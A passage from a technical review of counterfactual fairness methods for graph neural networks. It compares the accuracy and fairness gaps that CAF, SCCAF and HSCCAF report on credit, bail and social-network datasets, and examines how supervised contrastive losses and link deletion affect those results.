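| Bail | F1 | 80.4 | 83.1 |
| Bail | Parity gap | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Bail | Equal opportunity gap | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Credit Defaulter | AUC | 75.6 | 73.4 |
| Credit Defaulter | F1 | 82.1 | 83.6 |
| Credit Defaulter | Parity gap | 10.9 | 8.6 |
| Credit Defaulter | Equal opportunity gap | 9.4 | 6.9 |

Both fairness gaps shrank on all three datasets. AUC fell by more than two points on both credit datasets and rose by about one on Bail, where GraphSAGE's AUC had a standard deviation of 2.1. On the credit datasets, CAF therefore ranked people somewhat less accurately, but it was much fairer on German Credit and slightly fairer on Credit Defaulter.

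Even this comparison is unreliable, because Guo and colleagues probably copied their GraphSAGE figures from earlier papers. Their figures for German Credit are identical to Agarwal and colleagues', and their figures for Bail and Credit Defaulter are identical to Ma and colleagues'. Ma and colleagues' version of Credit Defaulter has 137,377 links, while Guo and colleagues list 1,436,858. On Bail, Agarwal and colleagues' run of GraphSAGE had an AUC of 91.3 and a parity gap of only 1.8 points. Compared with that run, CAF gained nothing in AUC and had a slightly larger parity gap. On Credit Defaulter, Agarwal and colleagues' run had a parity gap of 15.7 points, so CAF's gain in fairness would look much larger against it.

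Guo and colleagues also generated a network of 2,000 people from CAF's causal model, drawing each person's attribute and label independently. Zhao and Gordon's base-rate bound is zero for such data, so parity need not lower accuracy. With this synthetic data, they could also compute each person's true counterfactual and test versions of CAF without some of its components.

| Version | AUC | F1 | Predictions that change | Parity gap |
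|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 98.4 | 86.9 | 11.8% | 1.9 |
| CAF | 99.6 | 94.6 | 7.1% | 0.7 |
| CAF without the invariance loss | 99.3 | 94.7 | 10.4% | 1.6 |
| CAF without the sufficiency loss | 98.5 | 88.6 | 8.3% | 0.9 |
| CAF with matches from labelled people only | 98.8 | 92.0 | 9.7% | 1.4 |
| CAF without pre-training | 98.4 | 84.7 | 13.5% | 1.4 |

CAF is more accurate and fairer than GraphSAGE here. Without the invariance loss, it is about as accurate as the full version but hardly fairer than GraphSAGE. Without the sufficiency loss, it keeps most of its fairness but loses nearly all of its advantage in AUC. So the higher accuracy comes mainly from learning to predict links, an objective unrelated to fairness.

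The full version still changes 7% of its predictions when the attribute changes, so it only approximates counterfactual fairness. The synthetic data also follow CAF's assumptions exactly, which makes this its most favourable test. In Bail and Credit Defaulter, the groups' base rates differ, so the attribute and the label cannot be independent. On German Credit, Guo and colleagues found that raising either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ made the predictions fairer and less accurate.

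### The cost when the attribute affects the label

In *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) derived the smallest loss a perfectly counterfactually fair model can achieve. They assume that the hidden factors $U$ are independent of the attribute, and that a person's features and attribute together determine $U$ exactly, so each person has a single counterfactual.

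The best fair predictor is then an average. It takes the most accurate unconstrained prediction for the person, and the same for their counterfactual, and weights the two by the shares of the groups in the population:

$$\phi_{CF}(x, a) = p(a)\, \phi^*(x, a) + p(1-a)\, \phi^*(x_{1-a}, 1-a)$$

Here $\phi^*$ is the best unconstrained predictor, $a$ is the person's group, $p(a)$ is its share of the population, and $x_{1-a}$ are the features the person would have had in the other group. The unavoidable increase in the cross-entropy loss is

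$$I(A; Y \mid U)$$

the mutual information between the attribute and the label given $U$, which measures how much the attribute still reveals about a person's label once everything else about them is known. In CAF's causal model it is zero, because the content features alone determine the label.

Suppose instead that the attribute matters, and that the two groups are equally large. Each row below describes people with the same $U$.

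| Chance of a positive label in group A | In group B | Fair prediction for both | Accuracy without the constraint | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 30% | 45% | 65% | 55% |

For the people in the first row, the averaged prediction is less precise but still above 50%, so every yes-or-no decision stays the same. In the second row, the best unconstrained model accepts members of A and rejects members of B. A counterfactually fair model must make the same decision for both groups, and the better option, rejecting both, lowers accuracy by ten points. The loss is largest for people whose most likely label depends on their group.

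This differs from the loss under equal acceptance rates, where a model can offset decisions about one person with decisions about another. If belonging to group A raised the chance of a positive label by 20 points for half the people and lowered it by 20 for the rest, the base rates could be equal and the base-rate bound would be zero. Counterfactual fairness would still increase the loss, because the attribute carries information about every individual's label. A difference in base rates always implies some loss under Zhou and colleagues' assumptions, since it can only arise if the attribute affects the label of at least some people.

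Ma and colleagues' synthetic network illustrates that counterfactual fairness need not lower accuracy much. The average attribute value in a person's neighbourhood affects that person's label, but it adds at most 0.5 to a score whose other part has a standard deviation of about 7 if its 50 weights are standard normal. GEAR therefore had little useful information to discard, which fits its unchanged accuracy.

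Zhou and colleagues tested the averaging rule on synthetic data with known counterfactuals. It had the lowest error of the methods that achieved perfect counterfactual fairness, but a higher error than an unconstrained model. The fairness guarantee weakens when the counterfactuals are estimated. If predictions change by at most $L$ per unit of change in the features, and the estimated features are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the predictions for a person and their counterfactual can differ by up to $L\varepsilon$. With $L$ at 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, they can differ by up to 5 percentage points.

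They also used a simulated version of law school records, predicting first-year grades with gender as the sensitive attribute. Here the models had to estimate the counterfactuals. The version of their method that also trains on these estimates was fairer and more accurate than two earlier methods, though the unconstrained model again had the lowest error.

None of these experiments involves a graph, and a network makes the assumptions harder to defend. A person's counterfactual would have to specify who their friends would be, and each friend's counterfactual would have to do the same. The links in German Credit, Bail and Credit Defaulter follow a similarity rule that can be reapplied to the altered features, but no such rule exists for friendships on Pokec.

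### Whether counterfactual fairness brings group fairness

A simple argument suggests that counterfactual fairness implies equal acceptance rates across groups. If nothing influences both a person's attribute and their features, changing the attribute of everyone in group A would produce a population just like group B. If no prediction changes, the two groups must already have had the same acceptance rate. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this for a model of university admissions without such common influences. Under this condition, a perfectly counterfactually fair model is also subject to the base-rate bound.

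Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, went further and argued that a trivial change makes any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), who helped write the original definition of counterfactual fairness, disagrees in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He shows that for any predictor with equal acceptance rates, there is a causal model that fits the data but under which the predictor is not counterfactually fair. Data on acceptance rates therefore can't show whether a predictor is counterfactually fair, because the same data fit many causal models.

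Anthis and Veitch work out which group measure corresponds to counterfactual fairness in three situations. In all three, the attribute does not affect the true label, and the two are related only because of how the data was collected.

| How the relation arises | Example | Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in recording the label | Police bias affects which crimes end in prosecution | equal acceptance rates |
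| Selection that depends on the label | People who are ill, or wealthier, are more likely to have a lab test | equalized odds |
| Selection that depends on the features | A bank has data only on people who chose it, partly because of their finances | calibration |

Calibration means that accepted people are equally likely to have a positive label in both groups. Anthis and Veitch also prove that when the relation comes from selection on the features, the most accurate counterfactually fair model is the most accurate model on data without the selection. The same holds for selection on the label if the overall share of positives is unchanged. They found no simple condition for errors in the labels, so the result does little to support the argument that fairness recovers accuracy lost when records reflect prejudice.

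Trained models often keep a group gap even after their counterfactual scores become nearly perfect. On Credit Defaulter, GEAR changed only 0.1% of its predictions when the attribute was changed, yet its parity gap was 10.4 points. That is far too large to be chance, since sampling alone would produce an average gap of less than 2 points in a test set of about 6,000 people with 9% in the smaller group. On Ma and colleagues' synthetic network, which has 400 test cases, sampling would produce an average gap of about 4 points, so GEAR's 6.4 there is weak evidence of a real gap. Counterfactual fairness implies parity when nothing causes the attribute, as Ma and colleagues assume, so the gap on Credit Defaulter probably remains because their simulated counterfactuals are incomplete. They shift the averages of the features but leave any other difference between the age groups in place, and the network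 can still use it.

NIFTY's results are similarly mixed. The parity gap shrank in 13 of its 15 comparisons, and the average reduction across all 15 was 44%. But with GraphSAGE on the Bail dataset, the share of predictions that change when the sensitive attribute is flipped fell from 6.4% to 0.5%, while both group fairness gaps grew. The parity gap rose from 1.8 to 6.4 points and the equal opportunity gap from 2.2 to 5.2.

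Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, found the same pattern in photographs of faces, where they could check the comparison cases by eye. They used an image-editing model to change the apparent sex of people in test photographs, altering traits such as facial hair and jawline, and human annotators removed poor edits. One task was to predict whether a person in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, has blond hair. The equalized odds gap here is the larger of two differences between the groups, one in true positive rate and the other in false positive rate.

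| Training method | Accuracy | Predictions that change with sex | Equalized odds gap | Predictions that change with hair length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 10.3% | 47.1 | 15.3% |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.1% | 2.5% | 51.0 | 20.4% |
| Pairing with an ordinary model as teacher | 93.1% | 4.4% | 13.2 | 10.9% |

Counterfactual pairing trains the classifier to give a photograph and its edited version similar representations, much as NIFTY does with a graph and its flipped copy. It made predictions far more consistent but widened the gap between the sexes. Jung and colleagues attribute this to hair length, which is correlated with sex but not caused by traits such as a beard or a jawline. The edits therefore leave hair length unchanged, and a classifier that can no longer rely on the traits they do change relies more on hair length. They prove that the equalized odds gap of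 a counterfactually fair classifier is at most its greatest sensitivity to a trait like hair length.

Their remedy trains the classifier to match an ordinary model's average representation of the two versions, because the ordinary model depended less on hair length. It closed most of the gap but lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. On a second set of faces, labelled for smiling, pairing also widened the gap slightly, from 7.7 to 8.7 points, and the remedy reduced it to 1.9. The parallel with graphs is only suggestive, but friends' features could act as hair length did, since NIFTY's flip leaves them unchanged.

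The result of an audit also depends on which causal model the auditor assumes. Ten variables allow about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ causal graphs, and data alone usually cannot single one out. Valério and colleagues therefore used an algorithm to infer causal graphs from many resampled versions of a dataset, and repeated the audit for each graph. In a synthetic example with an attribute and two features, they counted the people whose negative prediction became positive when the attribute changed. For a logistic regression, the share was 58% if they assumed only that the attribute comes before the features, and 0.4% if they also ruled out an effect on the first feature. With no assumptions, the average was 21%, with a plausible range of 0% to 60%.

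Valério and colleagues then audited three classifiers that predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, will reoffend. None used race as an input, so flipping the race entry would have changed no predictions. When they instead assumed that race, age and sex can influence a defendant's criminal record but not the reverse, between 27% and 42% of the white defendants predicted not to reoffend would have been predicted to reoffend had they been Black. Ma and colleagues tested GEAR with several causal models and found generally consistent results, but they published the figures for only one.

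## Adding supervised contrastive terms to recover accuracy

CAF narrowed the fairness gaps on all three of its real datasets, but its AUC fell by more than two points on the two credit datasets. In *Fair Graph Neural Network with Supervised Contrastive Regularization*, Tavassoli Kejani, Dornaika and Loubes (2024) attribute the drop in accuracy to CAF's training losses and claim that adding two more losses improves both accuracy and fairness. They call the drop drastic, which overstates CAF's published results, in which F1 rose on all three datasets and AUC rose on Bail.

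Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues (2026) describe two limitations of CAF. First, CAF pulls together the content parts of people with the same label but different groups, and ignores pairs with the same label and the same group. In the loan example, A1 and A2 are both good risks in group A. CAF pulls each of them towards similar good risks in group B but never compares them with each other. The prediction loss uses both labels, but Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues consider it too weak to make a whole class similar and push the other class away. They conclude that CAF's content part holds less information about the label than it could.

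The second limitation is that CAF pulls together the environment parts of people in the same group with different labels, but has no term that separates the two groups. Identical environment parts for everyone would perfectly satisfy that pull while containing no information about the group.

CAF indirectly makes up for part of the first limitation. If the same person in group B is among the nearest matches of both A1 and A2, CAF pulls both towards that person and so towards each other. The more serious limitation is probably that only the prediction loss pushes the two classes apart.

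### How a contrastive loss works

A contrastive loss considers one item at a time, which researchers call the anchor. It raises the anchor's similarity to some items, the positives, relative to its similarity to the rest, the negatives. In the self-supervised version, which needs no labels, the only positive is an altered copy of the anchor. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, extended the loss to labelled data by treating every item of the anchor's class as a positive. Applied to CAF's content parts, their loss is

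$$L_{sc} = \sum_{i} \frac{-1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(c_i \cdot c_p / \tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(c_i \cdot c_a / \tau)}$$

where $c_i$ is the content part of the anchor $i$, $P(i)$ is the set of other nodes in its class, and $a$ runs over all nodes except the anchor. If every content part has length 1, the product $c_i \cdot c_p$ is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities.

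Suppose the temperature is 0.5 and an anchor has one other node of its own class, at a cosine similarity of 0.2, and two nodes of the other class, at 0.6 and 0.1. Dividing by the temperature and taking exponentials gives 1.49, 3.32 and 1.22. The same-class node makes up 25% of the total, and the loss, which is the negative log of that share, is 1.40. After training, the same-class node might be at 0.9 and the other two at 0.1 and −0.2. The exponentials are then 6.05, 1.22 and 0.67, the same-class node makes up 76% of the total, and the loss is 0.27.

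Khosla and colleagues also derived how hard the loss pushes on each node. The push on a wrong-class node is proportional to its share of the total, which before training was 55% for the node with similarity 0.6 and 20% for the node with similarity 0.1. The loss therefore pushes 2.7 times as hard on the one closer to the anchor. At a temperature of 0.1, it would push 148 times as hard, and the more distant node would hardly matter.

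In image classification, this loss gave small but consistent gains. Khosla and colleagues reached 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, 0.8 points above the best result then reported for the same type of network. The exact formula made a larger difference. With a smaller network, averaging over the positives outside the logarithm, as above, gave 78.7%, and averaging inside it gave 67.4%. Khosla and colleagues first trained the representations with the contrastive loss, then trained a simple classifier on the frozen representations. The graph methods instead add the contrastive loss to the prediction loss and train everything together, so the gains on images may not carry over.

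### SCCAF

The 2024 method, SCCAF, keeps all of CAF's losses and adds the supervised contrastive loss on the content parts and an environmental loss on the environment parts:

$$L_{env} = \frac{1}{n K'} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in M(i)} d(e_i, e_j)$$

where $n$ is the number of people, $e_i$ is the environment part of person $i$, $d$ is a distance, and $M(i)$ is a set of $K'$ people from the other group whose representations are close to that of person $i$. The total loss is

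$$L = L_{pred} + \alpha L_{inv} + \beta L_{suf} + \omega L_{sc} - \eta L_{env}$$

Because of the minus sign, training increases the distance between the groups' environment parts. Suppose the environment part is a single number, a person's value is 0.4, and the two nearest people in the other group have values of 0.5 and 0.7. Changing the person's value to −0.5 would increase the average distance from 0.2 to 1.1 and lower the total loss. If $d$ is the straight-line distance, as in the 2026 version, it has no upper limit, so only the other losses keep the groups from moving apart indefinitely.

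The classifier uses only the content part, so the environmental loss is meant to help it indirectly. If the environment part captures the group and the two parts stay perpendicular, less group information should remain in the content part.

SCCAF is trained in two phases. In the first, the network learns from people with known labels, using the prediction loss and the two new losses, and then assigns pseudo-labels to everyone else. In the second, it uses all five losses, and the contrastive loss covers everyone. A wrong pseudo-label can therefore do more harm than in CAF, because it pulls a person's content part towards those of everyone predicted to be in that wrong class, rather than those of only ten such people.

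The weight $\omega$ is hard to interpret because the formula sums the contrastive loss over all anchors, while the prediction loss is an average. Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues (2024) set $\omega$ to 0.01. On German Credit, which has 1,000 people, each anchor's loss is about 6.9 when all similarities are equal, so the sum is about 6,900 and the weighted term is about 69. A classifier that guesses at random has a prediction loss of 0.69. The code probably averages over the anchors, but anyone who implements the formula as printed would get a different method.

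The table compares SCCAF with CAF and with plain GraphSAGE, the network both build on. The figures are averages over five random splits of the data.

| Dataset | Measure | GraphSAGE | CAF | SCCAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | AUC | 62.1 | 59.8 | 66.1 |
| German Credit | F1 | 73.2 | 81.4 | 82.4 |
| German Credit | Parity gap | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| German Credit | Equal opportunity gap | 4.6 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
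| Bail | AUC | 97.2 | 97.5 | 98.0 |
| Bail | F1 | 93.4 | 94.4 | 95.5 |
| Bail | Parity gap | 7.1 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Bail | Equal opportunity gap | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Credit Defaulter | AUC | 71.9 | 65.8 | 70.0 |
| Credit Defaulter | F1 | 78.6 | 86.4 | 86.8 |
| Credit Defaulter | Parity gap | 10.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Credit Defaulter | Equal opportunity gap | 9.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

Compared with CAF, SCCAF had a higher AUC on all three datasets. The clearest gain was 4.3 points on Credit Defaulter, where the standard deviations were 2.4 for CAF and 1.4 for SCCAF. The gain of 6.3 points on German Credit is larger, but CAF's AUC there varied by 5.9 points. The equal opportunity gap shrank slightly on Bail and Credit Defaulter and by 2.6 points on German Credit. The parity gap shrank only on German Credit. (F1 is a poor guide on the two credit datasets, because accepting everyone would score about as well.)

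On Credit Defaulter, SCCAF recovered about two thirds of the AUC that CAF had lost relative to GraphSAGE, but remained 1.9 points behind GraphSAGE. On German Credit, SCCAF was 3.9 points ahead of GraphSAGE, which is less than the 5.4-point standard deviation of GraphSAGE's own AUC. On Bail, all three methods were within a point of each other. These results are therefore stronger evidence that SCCAF improves on CAF's accuracy than that fairness no longer lowers accuracy.

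A further experiment on Bail also suggests that the two losses do not remove the trade-off between predictive performance and fairness. When Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues varied $\omega$ and $\eta$ with the other weights fixed, raising either weight generally improved one and worsened the other, though the trade-off was weaker than in CAF.

### Deleting links before training

Before the main training, the 2026 method HSCCAF sorts links into four types by whether the two people have the same predicted label and whether they belong to the same group. It then deletes every link between people of the same group with different predicted labels. In message passing, such a link mixes a person's representation with that of someone from the other class and makes the representations of group members more alike.

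For example, a network might have ten links, of which six join people of the same class and seven join people of the same group.

| Type of link | Same class | Same group | Number | Class homophily after deleting one | Group homophily after deleting one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | yes | yes | 4 | 56% | 67% |
| II | yes | no | 2 | 56% | 78% |
| III | no | yes | 3 | 67% | 67% |
| IV | no | no | 1 | 67% | 78% |

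Class homophily starts at 60% and group homophily at 70%. Only deleting a type III link both raises class homophily and lowers group homophily. Deleting all three type III links raises class homophily to 6 of the 7 remaining links (86%) and lowers group homophily to 4 of 7 (57%).

Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues prove that this always holds. If a network has $m$ links, of which $N_c$ join people of the same class and $N_s$ join people of the same group, deleting $k$ type III links changes the two homophilies by

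$$\frac{N_c\, k}{m(m-k)} \ge 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{k\,(N_s - m)}{m(m-k)} \le 0$$

In the example, one figure rises by 18/70 (26 points) and the other falls by 9/70 (13 points). One line of the proof gives the wrong sign for type II links, but the conclusion still holds. Since every further deletion moves both figures in the desired direction, HSCCAF deletes all type III links and needs no parameter to set how many to delete. FairDrop, by contrast, removes links within groups whether or not they join people of the same class.

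The theorem assumes true labels, but HSCCAF has to use pseudo-labels for most people, and the published homophily figures show that it deleted many links between people of the same class as a result. On German Credit, group homophily fell from 80% to 74%. HSCCAF knows everyone's group, so all the deleted links joined people of the same group, and the fall implies that it deleted about 23% of all links. If all of these had joined people of different classes, class homophily would have risen from 59% to 77%. It rose only to 62%, so about half of the deleted links must have joined people of the same class. On Credit Defaulter, the same calculation gives about 60%, compared with 67% of all links, so the deletion there was only slightly better than a random choice of links within groups.

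Mistakes of this kind can reinforce themselves. In the loan example, the first model wrongly rejects B3. If B3 had links to everyone else in group B, HSCCAF would delete the links to B1, B2 and B4, whom the model accepts, and keep only the link to B5, who really is a bad risk. Message passing would then make B3 look like a worse risk.

Deletion also leaves type I links, which connect people of the same class and group and are the majority in a strongly divided network. On Pokec-n, group homophily fell only from 95% to 93%. It fell most on NBA, from 72% to 59%.

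### What HSCCAF gained over GraphSAGE and CAF

HSCCAF trains a first network on the prediction loss alone, deletes the links, and then trains on the same five losses as SCCAF, updating the pseudo-labels every five rounds. It also replaces the cosine and temperature in the contrastive loss with a different measure of similarity:

$$\Phi(c_i, c_j) = \frac{1 + \cos(c_i, c_j)}{1 + k\,(1 - \cos(c_i, c_j))} - 1$$

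With $k = 0$, this is the cosine. With $k = 1$, a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.73 and a cosine of 0.6 becomes 0.14, so only closely aligned nodes count as similar. According to the description of the method, the loss uses only labelled nodes, but the formula selects positives by pseudo-label.

| Dataset | Method | Balanced accuracy | AUC | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
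| German Credit | GraphSAGE | 60.9 | 65.8 | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| German Credit | CAF | 57.6 | 61.9 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| German Credit | HSCCAF | 60.0 | 63.7 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Bail | GraphSAGE | 81.8 | 88.5 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Bail | CAF | 85.6 | 91.8 | 6.4 | 2.1 |
| Bail | HSCCAF | 84.7 | 90.5 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| Credit Defaulter | GraphSAGE | 69.5 | 75.6 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Credit Defaulter | CAF | 67.4 | 73.5 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
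| Credit Defaulter | HSCCAF | 69.1 | 73.4 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| NBA | GraphSAGE | 65.8 | 74.6 | 9.2 | 12.9 |
| NBA | CAF | 67.9 | 73.6 | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| NBA | HSCCAF | 67.6 | 74.6 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Pokec-n | GraphSAGE | 64.4 | 69.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Pokec-n | CAF | 62.4 | 65.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Pokec-n | HSCCAF | 64.3 | 67.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

These figures cannot be combined with those from 2024 because GraphSAGE's AUC on Bail was 97.2 in the earlier paper and is 88.5 here. That difference is larger than any gain from the added losses.

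HSCCAF had smaller fairness gaps than GraphSAGE on all five datasets. Its AUC was about two points lower on German Credit, Credit Defaulter and Pokec-n, two points higher on Bail, and level on NBA. The drop is clearest on Credit Defaulter, where the standard deviations were 0.3 and 1.2. In balanced accuracy, HSCCAF was within a point of GraphSAGE on the three datasets where its AUC was lower, and two to three points ahead on the other two. On Pokec-n, GraphSAGE's fairness gaps were already about two points, so there was little unfairness to remove.

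So on three of the five datasets, HSCCAF gave up some AUC for smaller gaps, and the two methods could be two points on the same trade-off curve. Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues did not plot the curves. They chose the training round with the highest value of

$$\text{balanced accuracy} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(100 - \Delta_{EO}) + (100 - \Delta_{SP})\big]$$

on the validation data. Under this rule, narrowing both gaps by one point is worth as much as one point of balanced accuracy. It favours a method with parameters that control fairness over one without, which is reasonable if the goal is a good compromise but does not show whether fairness lowered accuracy.

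HSCCAF also had many more settings to tune. The listed values of its seven parameters allow 9,450 combinations, while CAF, which lacks three of those parameters, would have only 90 over the same values. Some of HSCCAF's advantage over CAF may come from this larger search.

HSCCAF's AUC was one to two points higher than CAF's on German Credit, NBA and Pokec-n, about the same on Credit Defaulter, and 1.4 points lower on Bail. Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues say that HSCCAF's fairness gaps are smaller than CAF's in every case, but its equal opportunity gap on NBA is slightly larger. They also say that HSCCAF is the fairest method on Bail, which is true only of the equal opportunity gap. Four other fair methods had smaller parity gaps there, although all four also had lower AUC.

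One of those four, FairGB, has no supervised contrastive loss. It balances the groups during training by mixing people with real matches from the data. On Credit Defaulter it nearly matched HSCCAF, with an AUC of 73.5 and gaps of 3.8 and 2.8 points, though each gap varied by about 3 points between splits. On Pokec-n its AUC was 2.5 points higher than HSCCAF's, and its gaps were about one point larger. Results this good therefore do not require a supervised contrastive loss.

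### Separating the losses from the deleted links

The 2026 paper includes two ablations, one that removes link deletion from HSCCAF and one that adds it to CAF. Comparing these with the original CAF and HSCCAF separates the effect of the two losses from that of deleting links.

| Dataset | Measure | CAF | CAF with links deleted | CAF with the two losses | HSCCAF (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
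| German Credit | Balanced accuracy | 57.6 | 59.7 | 57.6 | 60.0 |
| German Credit | Equal opportunity gap | 6.2 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 3.4 |
| Bail | Balanced accuracy | 85.6 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 84.7 |
| Bail | Equal opportunity gap | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Credit Defaulter | Balanced accuracy | 67.4 | 67.6 | 69.0 | 69.1 |
| Credit Defaulter | Equal opportunity gap | 4.7 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| NBA | Balanced accuracy | 67.9 | 68.3 | 67.0 | 67.6 |
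| NBA | Equal opportunity gap | 4.3 | 8.3 | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| Pokec-n | Balanced accuracy | 62.4 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| Pokec-n | Equal opportunity gap | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Adding the two losses to CAF on the original graphs changed balanced accuracy by −0.9 to +1.7 points and widened the equal opportunity gap on four of the five datasets. On the edited graphs, they changed balanced accuracy by −0.7 to +1.5 points and narrowed the gap on all five.

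Most of these changes are too small to distinguish from chance. The largest gain in balanced accuracy, 1.7 points on Credit Defaulter, is smaller than CAF's standard deviation of 2.9 over the five splits. On NBA, the losses widened the equal opportunity gap by 3.9 points on the original graph and narrowed it by 3.7 on the edited one, but the standard deviations of these four versions range from 3.8 to 7.3. Only one change in either measure exceeds the standard deviations of both versions compared, and there the losses made fairness worse, widening the equal opportunity gap on German Credit from 6.2 to 8.8 points, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 1.9.

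The gap narrowed on all five edited graphs, but if the losses had no effect, this would still happen by chance one time in 32. On Bail and Pokec-n, it narrowed by only 0.3 and 0.2 points. All methods used the same five splits, so comparing them split by split could reveal a consistent effect that the separate standard deviations don't show. The paper reports only each method's average and standard deviation.

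The evidence for deleting links is somewhat stronger, at least when the two losses are also present. With both losses, deletion narrowed the equal opportunity gap from 8.8 to 3.4 points on German Credit and from 6.1 to 2.1 on Credit Defaulter, both by more than the standard deviation of either version. It also lowered AUC on Credit Defaulter from 74.7 to 73.4. But in CAF without the losses, deletion widened the parity gap on German Credit from 4.5 to 6.8 points and the equal opportunity gap on NBA from 4.3 to 8.3. The benefit seems to depend on combining deletion with the losses, but five splits are too few to establish that interaction.

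The two-by-two comparison adds or removes both losses at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the contrastive loss. The only test of that effect is a sweep of the loss's weight, $\omega$, on two datasets. On German Credit, raising $\omega$ narrowed both fairness gaps and raised balanced accuracy, AUC and F1. On Bail, fairness improved slightly and accuracy was stable. A similar sweep of the environmental loss's weight, with $\omega$ set to zero, had less regular effects. The German Credit result is the best evidence for the contrastive loss, but the dataset has only 1,000 people, and balanced accuracy on it varies by 3 to 6 points between splits.

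The best weight also differed widely between datasets. It was 0.7 on Credit Defaulter, 0.3 on German Credit, 0.09 on NBA and Pokec-n, and 0.03 on Bail. Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues tried no value below 0.03, so the best weight on Bail might be lower, or zero.

They also plotted the representations in two dimensions. In the German Credit plots, CAF's environment part does not separate men from women and its content part still carries some information about gender, while HSCCAF separates the two parts more cleanly. Compressing many dimensions into two can distort distances, however. A more direct test would train a new classifier to predict gender from the content part alone and compare its accuracy with chance.

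### Whether the loss can learn the group

*Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) showed how a supervised contrastive loss can itself make predictions less fair. Suppose 80% of people with a positive label belong to group A and 80% of those with a negative label belong to group B. Two people then belong to the same group 68% of the time if they share a label, but only 32% of the time if they don't. Group membership therefore helps predict which pairs should be similar, so the network can lower the loss by giving members of the same group similar representations.

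Their theorem covers this case. If each class consists mostly of one group, the loss falls as the representations gain information about the group. With two classes and two groups, the theorem requires more than 80% of each class to belong to its main group. The proof relies on approximations, such as assuming that similarities within groups rise by about the same proportion as similarities between groups fall.

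Park and colleagues identify a second problem when one group is larger. Every person is an anchor and every pair within a class counts equally, so the loss depends mostly on the majority. In Credit Defaulter, where 91% of people are in one age group, 83% of random pairs are two people from that group and fewer than 1% are two from the other. Minimising the loss can therefore produce compact, well-separated classes for the majority while leaving the minority's classes less well separated.

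Their remedy, FSCL, limits the negatives in the denominator of each anchor's loss to people of the same group and a different class. Since these negatives all share the anchor's group, learning the group no longer helps to tell them from the positives, and it raises the loss when the positive is from the other group. A second version, FSCL+, also gives each combination of class and group equal weight.

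They tested these losses on CelebA. In the table, the task is to predict whether annotators labelled a face attractive, and the sensitive attribute is sex. The gap is the average of the differences between the sexes in true positive rate and in false positive rate.

| Training loss | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (the ordinary prediction loss) | 79.6% | 27.8 |
| Supervised contrastive | 80.5% | 30.5 |
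| Supervised contrastive with an adversary | 76.6% | 21.0 |
| FSCL | 79.1% | 11.5 |
| FSCL+ | 79.1% | 6.5 |

The plain contrastive loss was more accurate than cross-entropy in eight of the nine combinations of task and sensitive attribute and had a larger fairness gap in five, so it does not always make a classifier less fair. FSCL+, a contrastive loss designed for fairness, had a much smaller gap than cross-entropy in all nine but was less accurate in eight, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, so it did not fully recover the accuracy.

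*Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) seems to contradict Park and colleagues, but the two results are compatible. The paper proves that the supervised contrastive loss reaches its minimum only when all members of a class have exactly the same representation. Such a representation contains no information about a person's group beyond what the class itself reveals, and a classifier that uses it would treat everyone in a class alike. This result describes where training would end if the network could produce any arrangement of points, while Park and colleagues describe what lowers the loss during real training, which stops before that point.

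*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning* (2023) proves that a network can minimise the supervised contrastive loss on its training data without giving members of a class the same representation on test data. In the networks it analyses, they share one only if the weights are the smallest that achieve the minimum. In SCCAF and HSCCAF, some of the class labels are pseudo-labels, so reaching the minimum would reproduce any bias in the first network's predictions.

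Neither SCCAF nor HSCCAF restricts the negatives to the anchor's own group, so the objection applies to both. It matters more when the label and the group are closely related, and in the standard graph datasets they are only weakly related. With Bail's base rates of 41% and 34% and groups of equal size, two people with the same label belong to the same group just over 50% of the time, and two people with different labels just under 50%. Learning the group would therefore barely reduce the contrastive loss. It would reduce the loss much more in data where one group receives most of the positive labels. The equal opportunity gaps are wider on four of the five original graphs, as expected if the objection is right, but most of these differences could be due to chance.

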